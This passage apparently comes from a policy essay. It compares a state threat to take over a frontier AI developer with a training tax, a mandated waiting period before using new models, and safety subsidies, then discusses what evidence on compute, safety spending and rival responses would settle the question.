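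Sacks also suspected that Amodei wanted rules that would hold back newer competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei about the danger of a commercial race but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it, and asked why the industry should set its own pace. The suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the proposal is wrong, since a rule can both help Anthropic and reduce risk.

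According to Alberto, the Chinese newspaper Global Times also described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI development, though Washington and Beijing agreed that month to set up a channel for AI incidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Thezvi replies that this objection applies only to a pause that leaves China free to continue.

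### Comparing the threat with a tax or a waiting period

A 43% tax on frontier training spending would reduce investment to $49 billion, as would a 30% risk of takeover. But owners would expect to gain $70 billion under the tax and only $49 billion under the takeover risk, so the takeover risk would give them a stronger reason to move assets or take money out. A tax can also exempt safety research, whereas a state that takes over a company gets the results of all its work, including its safety research.

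The threat of a takeover slows a firm only if its owners expect the state to underpay them. Using the threat to slow AI therefore means relying on courts not to enforce the "just compensation" that the Constitution requires. A tax doesn't have this problem, although Congress would have to pass it.

An official can also threaten a takeover without new legislation, which is an advantage if Congress does nothing. A capability trigger would act as an informal limit, since the firm in the earlier example stops just short of the threshold. But unlike Amodei's proposed law, such a limit doesn't reward a firm for making its model safer.

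That law would also make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop the next one, except for safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anthropic is trying a much shorter wait of 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

These waits would slow progress by less than their length, because researchers could keep using the older model. Suppose they would need 180 days to develop the new model's successor using the older model, and the new model would let them work twice as fast. They would finish in 90 days without a wait and in about 128 days with a 75-day wait, a delay of about 38 days. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by about a week.

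Under a tax or a waiting period, someone also has to decide what counts as safety work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic decides this itself, and that nobody outside the company can check when it would otherwise have started training its next model. A tax exemption for safety research, like repaying safety spending, would tempt developers to label other work as safety research. Independent evaluators could limit this only if they had access to the work itself.

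A subsidy for safety would not reduce useful investment. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses that use an AI model bear some of the cost when it goes wrong, so they will pay more for a safer one, which gives the developer a reason to invest in safety. A subsidy increases that investment further, but it costs public money and does nothing to slow a race in capabilities.

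### Which facts would settle the question?

The argument that the threat of a takeover makes AI safer by lowering investment depends on how strongly spending drives AI progress. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Critics quoted by Hyperdimensional replied that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing even faster. If computing explains most of the progress, lower investment would slow it considerably. But if AI systems are doing more of the research, a threatened developer could keep improving its models with the chips it already has.

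Another test is whether a firm threatened with takeover cuts safety work faster than training. Anthropic's November announcements did not include a safety budget, so outsiders can't compare spending on the two. Developers could publish how much of their computing and staff time goes to safety each quarter. If that share fell after a threat, it would support the view that threats make AI more dangerous, though a firm could also cut safety work because a rival had released something better.

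Researchers would also have to study how rivals respond to a threat against a single company. The June export order didn't last long enough for competitors to build data centres in response. A longer threat would give better evidence, especially if researchers could compare rivals that had access to spare chips with rivals that didn't.

Even with all these figures, the answer would depend on the harm that AI does to people outside the companies. Insurers could estimate the cost of ordinary accidents from past claims, but there are none for a catastrophe that has never happened. Someone who thinks each $100 billion invested adds a 1% chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe would accept a clumsy slowdown that someone who puts the chance at 0.01% would reject.
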